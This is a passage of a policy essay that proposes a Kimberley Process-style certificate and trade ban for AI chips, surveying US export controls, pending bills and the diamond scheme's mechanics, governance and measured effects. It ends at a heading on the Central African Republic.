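# A Kimberley-style certificate and trade ban for AI chips

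## What are AI chips, and who controls their trade today?

The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds, in force since 2003. Member governments issue a numbered certificate with every export of rough stones, and their traders may not trade rough stones with countries outside the scheme. The importing government can check the parcel against the certificate, and the trade ban gives outsiders a reason to join. AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, are also compact and expensive, and governments worry about where they go. A similar scheme is one way to keep track of them, but nobody appears to have published a full design for one. The nearest proposals are for a chip registry (a central record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location) and for agreements whose parties withhold chips from everyone else.

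Whether such a scheme would work depends on whether a certificate can follow the chips from one owner to the next, and whether exclusion would harm a non-member enough to matter. Even with good records, a ban would do little to a country that can buy equivalent chips elsewhere. But it could hurt despite sloppy records if the few firms that make the best chips all obeyed it.

Exclusion matters if it measurably delays some piece of AI work, such as training a model of a given size, or reduces the amount of AI work the non-member can do in a year. A higher price alone is not enough, since a rich government might pay double and carry on as before.

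A mark-up on chips can be converted into a delay. If a non-member has a fixed budget for chips and pays a mark-up of m over the legal price, it gets 1/(1 + m) as many chips as it otherwise would. A 10 percent mark-up reduces its chips by an eleventh, and a 50 percent mark-up by a third. If its stock of computing power would have doubled every year, having a third less puts it log₂(1.5) years behind, or about seven months. If the stock would have doubled every six months, the delay is half as long. Because chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, a mark-up on chips alone reduces total computing power by less than this. But diverted chips may also run out, whatever a buyer offers. A delay of two or three weeks would be hard to distinguish from ordinary delays in construction and delivery.

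### From design to data centre

An AI chip differs from a laptop processor mainly in how much arithmetic it does at once. Training or running a neural network consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and an AI chip has thousands of small circuits that do those multiplications in parallel. US regulators grade chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A certificate scheme would have to define which chips it covers, and it could use TPP to do so.

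Nvidia, based in California, designs the H200. Its chips make up well over half of the AI computing power on sale worldwide. AMD, another Californian company, is its closest rival on the open market, while Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC took about 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and roughly 90 percent of the revenue for the most advanced chips, with Samsung of South Korea a distant second. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing the finest circuits.

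Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base of silicon. TSMC does most of this packaging as well, largely in Taiwan, though specialist firms do some of it.

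Up to this point in the supply chain, an inspector could see every leading AI chip by visiting perhaps a dozen companies. Many more companies handle the chips afterwards. Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro fit them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. The biggest cloud companies buy those servers directly. Many other buyers go through distributors, resellers and smaller cloud firms, any of which may resell the machines. There is no public list of these firms.

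Even Nvidia does not seem to know where all its chips end up. Its head, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. One firm on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list reportedly kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. So a government could attach a certificate at the factory fairly easily, but the harder test would be whether it still worked at the third or fourth sale.

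### Export licences and the long reach of US law

Governments control this trade mainly through export licences, which sellers must obtain for a particular export before the goods leave. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for AI chips. It announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" the outcome depends on the buyer, the use and the safeguards.

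US licence rules for AI chips apply abroad as well as at the border. They would have little effect otherwise, because most of the chips are made in Taiwan. If a company in Singapore buys a server and sends it on to Thailand, the second shipment is a re-export, and US law can require a licence for it even if no American takes part. The same applies to an "in-country transfer", in which goods change hands within one country. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment, which is how it can cover a chip made in Taiwan. The version for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote its rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

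The rules also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau, has needed a licence for advanced chips wherever in the world it operates. BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 because the withdrawal of a later rule had left the point unclear (Wise 2026). But a sale inside the United States is not an export, so McGuire notes that the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker can buy AI chips there without a licence. A certificate first issued at the border would also miss such sales.

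In January 2025 BIS also told chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise, for instance because BIS had approved the designer (Bureau of Industry and Security, April 2026). A factory that cannot rebut the presumption must treat the chip as one that needs a licence. Because there are few such factories, BIS has fewer firms to watch than when it pursues resellers.

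### The US rules as of December 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest the United States has come to a worldwide scheme with insiders and outsiders. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). Close allies could buy chips freely, while China and other embargoed countries could not. The rest, more than 120 countries, would have had national caps on computing power, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter that welcomed the rule's end. Industry protested, as did US partners and allies. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026.

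BIS never enforced the tiers and caps, so there is no evidence of how they would have affected countries in the middle tier. The episode does suggest how those countries react when one government assigns them a tier. A Kimberley-style scheme would at least let them choose whether to join.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules on exports to China, moving the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the Federal Register notice, the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product, that making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American buyers, that the recipient has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance.

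*Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the rule's conditions. The total processing performance shipped to China and Macau must stay below half of what American customers receive of the same product. Applicants must submit their customer's screening procedures and name any remote users in eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. A day after BIS released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips of this class that enter the United States but are not meant for use there, including those passing through on the way to a foreign buyer.

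This is the part of US policy that looks most like a certification scheme, because an independent laboratory tests the chips and someone signs a statement about them. But the exporter signs that statement, and the laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Sampling is a sensible way to check that a model of chip performs as the seller claims, but it doesn't help anyone find out later whether a particular chip is still where it should be.

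China also appears to have restricted imports of AI chips. Mayer Brown cites reports from January 2026 that Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. If China is already turning these models away, it may lose less from a ban on them than its demand for computing power would suggest.

The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tightened controls when it took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS judges that these countries carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to buyers or places that the rules do not allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. The rule also restricts foreign data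 centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", after an executive order changed the term. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

The new licence requirements add to older ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores earlier requirements for three groups of countries on the US control lists, including China and Russia. Germany and Japan are in none of those groups, and an ordinary sale to a German company in Germany does not require a licence based on its destination.

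In the five new countries, whether a buyer needs a licence depends on who owns it. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips without a licence as long as the exporter reports the transaction. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting cycle starts on 1 December 2026. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. This may well be a reasonable way to ration scarce inspectors, but it also gives the Malaysian company and its government a grievance that a scheme with equal terms for all members could address.

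BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the US control system or bans on particular firms. These steps would penalise a country for failing to police a trade. A membership embargo, which bars members from trading the controlled good with non-members, rests on a similar idea. But here Washington alone would decide which countries had failed, and BIS has promised only to "consider" such steps. The rule also does not specify exactly what a country must do to stay in good standing.

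### Three bills in Congress

Congress may soon write some of this into law. Three bills are being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. None of the three had become law as of 5 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was outstanding, gave it on 3 December. The text of the whole package was due within days. McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year.

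When the AI OVERWATCH Act's House sponsor introduced it in December 2025, Mayer Brown described it as a procedural bill that would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license exports of advanced chips to China and six other places. The current version would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and, by McGuire's account, ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines. These are an older type than the extreme-ultraviolet machines but the best that Chinese factories can still buy. By July, Beijing had already denounced the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

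The Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring that chips be tracked. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and signals that show a chip's location. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection seems right about the quoted wording, but that wording doesn't stop the department from ordering audits at short notice.

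The industry's main American trade body called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the bill passes this month with the committee's deadline unchanged, the requirement may not take effect until December 2027.

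### The missing document

Exporters file licence applications, sign certifications, commission laboratory tests and report sales to American-owned data centres abroad. Nearly all of this paperwork goes to one agency in Washington. Apart from the exporter, customs officers in the importing country are best placed to know whether the goods arrived, but the US rules give them no role. The STRIDE Act, one of the bills Mayer Brown listed as pending in January 2026, would have the State Department coordinate with partner countries so that they strengthen their own controls on chip technology. That would usefully bring more governments into licensing, but each would still keep its own records.

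AI chips cross borders without a certificate that one government issues and another confirms. No common rule requires the exporting country to send the importing country a numbered list of the chips inside a rack of servers, or the importing country to confirm that they arrived.

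## How do the Kimberley Process certificate and trade ban work?

Rough diamonds have travelled with a document of this kind since 2003. Governments introduced it because rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were funding their wars with diamonds. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2000), a report by a panel of experts, cites an estimate by De Beers, then the dominant diamond company, that these "conflict diamonds" were worth about $255 million in 1999. That was less than 4 percent of world production. The rebels sold to the same dealers as everyone else, and few people could distinguish their stones from others once they entered the general trade.

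### The certificates for Angola and Sierra Leone

The Security Council first tried certificates one country at a time. In 1998 it banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate of origin, to cut off the income of UNITA, the main rebel movement. Van Bockstael's *Why Kimberley Process Certificates Lack a Standard Format and Layout* describes the first Angolan certificate as little more than a black-and-white photocopied form, which was easy to forge. Angola had a tamper-proof version by December 1999.

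UNITA still smuggled out at least $100 million worth of diamonds in 2000, according to a UN panel cited in the Mail & Guardian's *UNITA gem traders go underground* (2001). UN monitors later put all diamond smuggling from Angola at $1 million to $1.2 million a day and named Antwerp and South Africa as key points of sale or transit (UN News, 2001). Pambazuka News' *Angola* attributed most of the smuggled stones to tax evasion and to competitors of the official buying company, rather than to rebels. It also noted that Angola strictly controlled its legal exports while other countries had few controls on theirs. A certificate that only Angola issued therefore did not stop smugglers who could get stones across a border.

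In July 2000, the Security Council banned imports of Sierra Leone's rough diamonds until the country had a working certificate system. The United Nations (2000) announcement already included concerns about stones passing through neighbours such as Liberia. By October the government had a much better certificate than Angola's first attempt. It was numbered and on security paper, with an encrypted digital copy and a section for the importing country to confirm receipt. Officials also sent digital photographs of the packages. The US Secret Service examined the system for security flaws, and Van Bockstael writes that it passed easily.

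The UN Security Council's panel called the system "foolproof" for diamonds that entered official channels, but thought it irrelevant to the rebels' stones, most of which left through Liberia. Belgium recorded imports of 1.75 million carats (a carat is a fifth of a gram) of "Liberian" diamonds in 1999, although Liberia officially exported 8,500 carats and its mines could produce at most 150,000 a year. Many of these diamonds had probably never been in Liberia, since traders used its name to hide where stones came from. The panel found that several supposed exporters had no office at their addresses in Monrovia. Belgium also recorded imports of 449,000 carats from The Gambia in 1998, though that country has no diamond mines.

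For a few months, the ban on Sierra Leone's diamonds made matters worse. Some dealers had begun to export legally in early 2000, and the ban pushed them back to smuggling. The panel wrote that the ban "punished the victim and rewarded its enemies" because nobody had banned diamonds from the neighbouring countries.

Even with a more secure certificate, smugglers would have exported from countries that required none, so the panel wanted a worldwide scheme. In the meantime, it proposed that Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire adopt certificates like Sierra Leone's, and that the Security Council embargo their diamonds if they had not done so within six months. It recommended a complete embargo on Liberia until the country stopped trafficking and joined the certification system. The Kimberley Process later applied much the same threat to every country. Its negotiations had begun in May 2000, and ministers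 met in Interlaken, Switzerland, in November 2002 to establish the scheme.

### One parcel from mine to buyer

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone sells a parcel of rough diamonds to a buyer in Antwerp. The Kimberley Process's 16-page core document, along with a later amendment, sets the basic rules for the shipment. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) makes these rules law in Belgium.

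Each member must first have what the core document calls "internal controls", a system to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, but the member decides most of the details. The core document encourages governments to license mines, small-scale miners and everyone who buys, sells or carries rough stones, and to make dealers keep records for five years. In 2013 the members agreed to turn some recommendations into requirements from January 2015, and they reworded the rest so that "should" became "encouraged to". Licensing mines remained a recommendation. Internal controls matter because later checks compare the parcel with its papers, so they are unlikely to find a rebel's stones that are already in a licensed dealer's stock.

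The Sierra Leonean dealer submits the details of the shipment to the exporting authority, an office designated by the government, and declares that the stones are not conflict diamonds. The authority validates a certificate, and the stones are sealed in a tamper-resistant container with the certificate inside or attached to the outside. The core document does not require an official to look at the stones first. For exports from Europe, the EU regulation requires officials to verify that the contents match the certificate before they validate it, although they may use a risk analysis to choose which containers to open.

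The core document encourages the exporting authority to email its counterpart in Antwerp with the parcel's weight, value, certificate number and other details. If the parcel does not arrive before the certificate expires, the Antwerp office can then ask what happened. But the advance email is optional, and without it the office may not know to expect the parcel.

When the parcel reaches Antwerp, the importer must submit the container and certificate together to a designated office. The Council of the European Union's regulation allows import only if a member's authority has validated the certificate, the seals are unbroken, and the certificate clearly identifies the shipment. The office holds authenticated specimens of each member's certificate, stamps and signatures. It can open every container or select some by risk. The core document encourages but does not require opening the parcel at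 import.

If everything is in order, the office confirms this on the original certificate within ten working days. Otherwise it detains the shipment and, within a month, informs the authority that supposedly issued the certificate. It may release the stones if the problem was an innocent mistake that someone has corrected.

Finally, the core document requires the importing country to send the exporting authority a receipt that gives at least the certificate number, the number of parcels, the weight in carats, and the details of the importer and exporter. Sierra Leone can compare these with its own record. A missing receipt may mean that the parcel went somewhere else, and a lower weight may mean that someone removed stones on the way. A receipt for a certificate number that Sierra Leone never issued probably means that someone forged the certificate. This check is weaker because the core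 document sets no deadline for the receipt beyond "expeditiously".

Once the receipt is back, both governments have a record of the same shipment, and neither has to rely only on what the exporter reported.

### The certificate's fields

Members design their own certificates, but the core document sets a minimum. The certificate must have an English translation if it is in another language. The other required fields and features each support some check at import:

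| Required on the certificate | What an importing official can check |
|---|---|
| Title and a standard statement that members' rules were followed | That this is a Kimberley certificate and the exporting government vouches for the shipment |
| Unique number with a two-letter country code | Whether the exporting authority issued this number, and whether anyone has used it before |
| Resistance to tampering and forgery | Whether the paper and its security features match the specimen |
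| Issuing authority, and validation by the exporting authority | Whether the right office issued it and the stamps and signatures are genuine |
| Dates of issue and expiry | Whether someone is reusing an old certificate |
| Exporter and importer | Whether these are the firms on the invoice and, where there is a licence list, on that list |
| Country of origin, if all the stones come from one country | Whether that country is under an embargo and could plausibly have mined this much |
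| Weight in carats | Whether the stones weigh what they should |
| Value in US dollars | Whether a valuer agrees, and whether the price per carat is plausible for the stated origin |
| Number of parcels | Whether a parcel is missing or someone has added one |
| Customs code | Whether the stones are of the declared type |

Weight and value are more useful together because they give the value per carat, which an official can compare with that of the stated country's usual exports. In the first eight months of 2000, one Belgian company's "Liberian" imports averaged $1,923 per carat, according to the Security Council's panel. Liberia's official exports had averaged $105 per carat the year before. An official who compared the two figures could see that the stones were very unlikely to be ordinary Liberian production.

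None of the certificate's required fields identifies an individual stone. The core document defines a parcel as one or more diamonds packed together and "not individualised". Suppose a certificate covers one parcel of 500 carats worth $100,000. If someone swaps half the stones for others of equal weight and value before the container is sealed, every field on the certificate will still be correct. Sealing the container gives some protection against later swaps, but the certificate still can't reveal a swap.

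An expert can sometimes spot a diamond whose documents give the wrong origin. A London dealer showed the panel six diamonds with an asking price of $1 million and complete documents from South Africa. He and his colleagues were fairly certain that the stones came from Namibia. But few customs offices have such experts, and even experts have to rely on judgement. AI chips are easier to trace than diamonds because a manufacturer can give each one a serial number.

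Van Bockstael, who chairs the scheme's working group of diamond experts, writes that customs agents and traders have complained for years that the variety of certificates makes counterfeits harder to spot. Negotiators made a last attempt at a common layout in Ottawa in early 2002, but got caught up in a dispute about the logo, which the scheme then adopted too late to put on the certificates. An official who doubts a certificate should contact the authorities of the countries involved, the scheme's chair and its monitoring group, according to the Kimberley Process' *Enforcement* page.

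The Kimberley Process has been slow to replace paper certificates. In 2024 it received a trial version of a digital certificate that uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Two years later India's commerce secretary was still calling for members to adopt digital certificates gradually and voluntarily (IANS, *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi*, 2026). Sierra Leone had an encrypted digital certificate in 2000, and Van Bockstael thinks no country has matched its security since.

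### Re-exports and mixed parcels

The Sierra Leonean certificate covers only the journey to Antwerp. A dealer there may sort the stones by size and quality, combine some of them with stones from Botswana and Canada, and sell the new parcel to a cutter in India. The dealer needs a new certificate from an EU authority to export that parcel.

The authority must have conclusive evidence that the stones entered the EU lawfully. If the exporter belongs to a diamond organisation on an approved list, a signed declaration can be enough. These organisations require their members to guarantee in writing on every invoice that the stones are not conflict diamonds, and to have an independent auditor check the records. The organisations must expel members who seriously break the rules. So between borders, the link between a stone and its earlier certificate is mostly the dealers' own paperwork.

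A "parcel of mixed origin" contains rough diamonds from two or more countries. The core document requires the certificate to name a country of origin only when all the stones in the parcel come from the same country. The Indian importer can see that the mixed parcel came from the EU, its "country of provenance" (the last member that exported it), but the certificate need not mention Sierra Leone, Botswana or Canada.

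This suits dealers, who sort stones by quality and would otherwise have to keep separate piles for each country. It also means a government can't use the certificate to keep out one country's diamonds once dealers have mixed them with others. During the negotiations somebody suggested a separate "Certificate of Legitimacy" for countries that trade diamonds but do not mine them, but the members chose one type of certificate for every shipment. As Van Bockstael points out, a Kimberley certificate is therefore not necessarily a certificate of origin.

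For chips, the equivalent of mixing diamonds would be a reseller combining servers from several purchases into one order. If the new certificate did not list the earlier certificates, an importer would know only which country had sent the servers last.

### The ban on trade with non-members

A single line in the core document requires members to ensure that nobody imports rough diamonds from a non-member or exports them to one. EU law enforces both bans. An import needs a certificate from an authority in a listed member country, and an EU authority may issue an export certificate only if the stones are actually going to a member.

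A non-member cannot issue a valid certificate, so an Antwerp official must refuse its stones and doesn't have to decide whether its mines are free of rebels. The ban also removes the easy route through Liberia that Sierra Leone's rebels had used. If Liberia is outside the scheme, a smuggler who takes stones there cannot legally sell them on to Belgium, Israel or India.

A seller outside the scheme can still try to smuggle diamonds into a member country and obtain a certificate there by lying about where they came from. The embargo shifts the problem from countries without controls to the members with the weakest controls. How much the embargo costs an outsider depends on how often this smuggling succeeds and how many of the world's buyers are inside the scheme.

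Countries can end their exclusion by joining. The core document opens membership "on a global, non-discriminatory basis" to any applicant willing and able to meet the requirements. An applicant notifies the chair through diplomatic channels and supplies details of its laws and procedures. The chair circulates these details to the members within a month.

A country does not need to process goods in transit as imports and then as exports. If the parcel from Sierra Leone changes planes in Paris on its way to Dubai, French authorities only have to ensure that it leaves unopened and in the same state as it arrived. The EU regulation also requires the original certificate to make clear that the parcel is in transit to a member outside the EU. The core document's definition of transit includes changes of vehicle, time in a warehouse, and passage through a non-member, where the scheme has no officials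 who could check the seals.

Before the scheme, the record of a diamond's origin was easily lost when the stone passed through a third country. In 1999 Britain recorded Switzerland, which has no diamond mines, as the country of origin for 41 percent of its unsorted rough imports. The stones had passed through duty-free warehouses at Zurich and Geneva airports, where firms could open parcels, mix the contents and issue new invoices. Switzerland had kept no statistics on this trade. The core document covers such warehouses by defining imports and exports as physical movements into and out of any part of a member's territory, whatever its tax status. Since 2015 it has also required officials to process shipments to and from free trade zones like any others. Firms can no longer treat a parcel as being in transit if they open it in one of these warehouses.

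AI chips would need a similar exemption because servers often pass through large air-freight hubs. A seal could protect a crate during a brief stop, but it would be no use once a buyer had unpacked the servers.

### Customs codes, statistics and polishing

The scheme covers natural diamonds that are "unworked or simply sawn, cleaved or bruted". Bruting is the grinding that gives a stone its rough outline before the cutter adds the facets. These stones fall under international customs codes 7102.10 (unsorted), 7102.21 (industrial) and 7102.31 (non-industrial), so a customs officer can use the code on a declaration to decide whether a shipment needs a certificate. The scheme excludes laboratory-grown diamonds because its core document defines a diamond as a natural mineral.

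The statistics use the same codes. Members should publish the weight and value of their rough diamond imports and exports within two months of the end of each quarter. They should also report how many certificates they validated for export and how many shipments arrived with one. Production figures are due every six months. Where possible, the trade figures should show where the stones were mined and which country sent them.

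These numbers allow two checks. One country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports, and no country can export more than it mines, imports and takes out of stock. Between 1993 and 1999, Guinea reported exports of 2.7 million carats worth $256 million, while Belgium recorded 4.8 million carats from Guinea worth $805 million. Guinea recorded no diamond imports that could explain the gap. The Security Council's panel thought a global scheme "with teeth" would have made such mismatches impossible. That may be too optimistic, since a dealer who gets false documents in Guinea can make both countries' figures agree. But to get them, the dealer has to either find help in Guinea or fool an official there.

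The statistics are better for detecting large frauds than small ones. If a country mines a million carats a year, an extra thousand could easily go unnoticed among rounding and changes in dealers' stocks. The figures also appear months after the stones have moved, and by then a cutter may have polished the stones.

The scheme stops covering diamonds once they are polished. Polished diamonds have a different customs code and need no Kimberley certificate, and members can trade them with non-members. IANS reports that India cuts and polishes more than 90 percent of the world's diamonds, so most stones leave the scheme there. In 2025 India imported about 106 million carats of rough diamonds, worth around $11 billion.

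The diamond scheme can end at the cutter's workshop because its purpose is to keep rebels from selling rough stones. By the time a stone is polished, the miner has been paid. Governments worry about what the final buyer does with AI chips, so a chip scheme that ended at delivery would leave out most of the information they want.

### Governance

The Kimberley Process has no treaty. Its core document formally consists of recommendations, and nearly every duty in it begins with "should". The rules bind a diamond dealer only because each member puts them into national law, as the EU did with its regulation. Members are supposed to have "dissuasive and proportional penalties", but they set them themselves. This arrangement let governments start quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, but it also means that no court can order a member to comply.

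Members meet in a plenary once a year and decide by consensus. If they can't reach consensus, the chair holds consultations, but the core document provides no vote to break the deadlock. Changes to the document also require consensus. Industry bodies and civil society groups attend as observers, so they can argue for a change but can't take part in adopting it.

When there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, the plenary can decide on a review mission by other members, but the country it would visit must consent to the mission and to its size, membership and terms of reference. The mission's report goes to a restricted part of the scheme's website, and everyone involved is supposed to keep the discussions confidential. The core document contains no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, although members have since found ways to suspend some. If a chip scheme copied these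 rules, a country suspected by other members of passing chips to outsiders could refuse to let a review mission see its data centres.

### Membership and the New Delhi plenary

The scheme's 60 members represent 86 countries, because the EU and its member states count as one member, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026). The scheme has long estimated that its members produce about 99.8 percent of the world's rough diamonds. That leaves non-members with very few stones to trade among themselves.

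Fifty-one members took part in the plenary in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026, in person or online. They adopted four decisions, all administrative. Two concerned money for the scheme's secretariat, which opened in Botswana in 2024. A third covered what happens when there is no vice-chair, and the last chose Armenia as vice-chair for 2027 and chair for 2028. The monitoring group finalised six reports on review visits. The scheme's 60 members submitted 54 annual reports for 2025.

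Kimberley Process members again failed to agree on what a conflict diamond is. The current definition covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* explains that it leaves out violence by governments. A diamond can therefore have a valid certificate even if a government used its soldiers to seize the mine. The president of the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, had told the opening session, "We need a decision on two words." A coalition of civil society groups said afterwards that the members could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds help to finance Russia's war in Ukraine.

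The previous plenary, in Dubai in November 2025, had also ended without consensus. The EU's diplomatic service expressed regret at this in EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), while the civil society coalition said that all sides had used vetoes. African producers had proposed new wording that May. The World Diamond Council said the proposal had broad support, but that was not enough to adopt it under the consensus rule.

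Diamonds change so little that the scheme has kept nearly the same definition for more than two decades. If a chip scheme used a performance threshold to decide which chips needed certificates, it would have to revise the threshold every year or two as new chips came out, and under the Kimberley rules any member could block the revision.

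## Did the Kimberley Process make trade outside it costly?

A ban on trade with outsiders is a useful threat only if it costs them money. With diamonds, the loss should appear as a discount, because anyone who buys from a rebel group or an excluded country has to smuggle the stones and may lose them to customs. If a certified stone sells for $100 and an identical stone without a certificate sells for $80, exclusion costs the seller a fifth of its diamond income.

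Nobody seems to have measured the discount on diamonds sold outside the Kimberley Process well. Economists have studied officially recorded trade between countries and fighting near diamond deposits, while investigators have followed stones smuggled out of the few countries the scheme has excluded. The scheme probably did reduce fighting in Africa's diamond areas. But the one country it shut out for more than a decade kept mining, and smugglers took most of the stones abroad.

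### Fighting near diamond rivers

Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, tested whether the scheme reduced armed conflict in Africa. They divided the continent into squares of half a degree of latitude and longitude, about 55 kilometres across at the equator. Of the 10,128 squares in their sample, 689 were likely to contain alluvial diamonds, which rivers carry away from the rock where they formed. People can dig for these with simple tools, so they are the diamonds that rebels have usually relied on for money. The economists relied on a map that uses geology and the course of rivers to predict where such diamonds are, because records of actual mining are poor and fighting affects where people mine.

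The study recorded whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013. It then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the diamond squares with the change in the other squares. In its simplest form, the effect is (D₂ − D₁) − (N₂ − N₁), where D is the share of diamond squares with a battle in a year, N is the same share for the other squares, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after the scheme began. The full version also adjusts for each square's usual level of violence and for continent-wide changes from year to year.

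In an average year before the Kimberley Process, 8.6 percent of squares with diamonds had a battle, compared with 3.6 percent of other squares. Between 2002 and 2005, the figure for diamond squares fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest, more than half its earlier level. The estimated effect was larger in later years, at 6.5 to 7.2 points, but that may be partly because fighting increased in places without diamonds.

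The Kimberley Process's early effect is hard to separate from the end of two civil wars. The process formally began in January 2003, but Binzel and colleagues count 2002 as its first year because negotiators had asked countries to start issuing certificates as soon as they could. Sierra Leone's government declared its civil war over in January 2002, and Angola's war ended that April, soon after the army killed UNITA's leader. Without these two countries, the effect for 2002 to 2005 is only about half as large, and the evidence for it is weak (significant only at the 10 percent level). In the two later periods, the effect without them is 4.0 and 4.5 points, and the evidence is much stronger.

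A further check compares diamond squares only with other squares in the same country and year. This should remove the effect of a peace deal that calms a whole country, and the reduction is still 4.5 points in the first period and 3.7 in the second. The check can't remove the problem entirely, because rebels who fight over diamond fields will stop fighting there when their war ends, whatever ended it.

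Other checks support the result. Diamond squares and other squares had followed similar trends before 2002. A second database of armed conflicts gives almost the same effect for the first period, 5.1 points. Binzel and colleagues found no comparable change in 4,405 squares suited to small-scale gold mining, which the scheme does not cover. If something else had reduced conflict around Africa's small mines in general, conflict should have fallen in the gold areas too.

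Earlier researchers found a smaller effect or had weaker data. Binzel and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Heffernan, who compared whole countries and found a reduction in conflict, and a 2017 study by Berman and colleagues, who found no substantial effect. But Berman's group mainly studied industrial mines, and most conflict diamonds come from small diggings.

The scheme probably reduced fighting, though by less than the headline figure for its first years. But the study doesn't separate members from non-members. Nearly all of Africa's big producers joined at the start, and the scheme probably changed the trade in non-member countries too. The reduction could therefore have come from better controls inside member countries as easily as from the ban on trade with non-members.

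### Recorded trade

Borsky and Leiter (2022) studied the ban more directly in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*. They found that two countries traded more rough diamonds by value when both were members. The gain did not depend on the exporter's wealth, and both small traders and big hubs benefited. The scheme also made armed conflict a greater obstacle to exports, so countries with internal wars exported fewer rough diamonds.

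That is roughly the pattern one would hope for, with easier trade for members and harder trade for countries at war. But trade statistics include only declared stones. When a country joins, stones that traders used to smuggle may appear in the figures and look like new trade. Stones from a country that the scheme shuts out may disappear from the figures but still end up in Antwerp.

### The embargo on the Central African Republic

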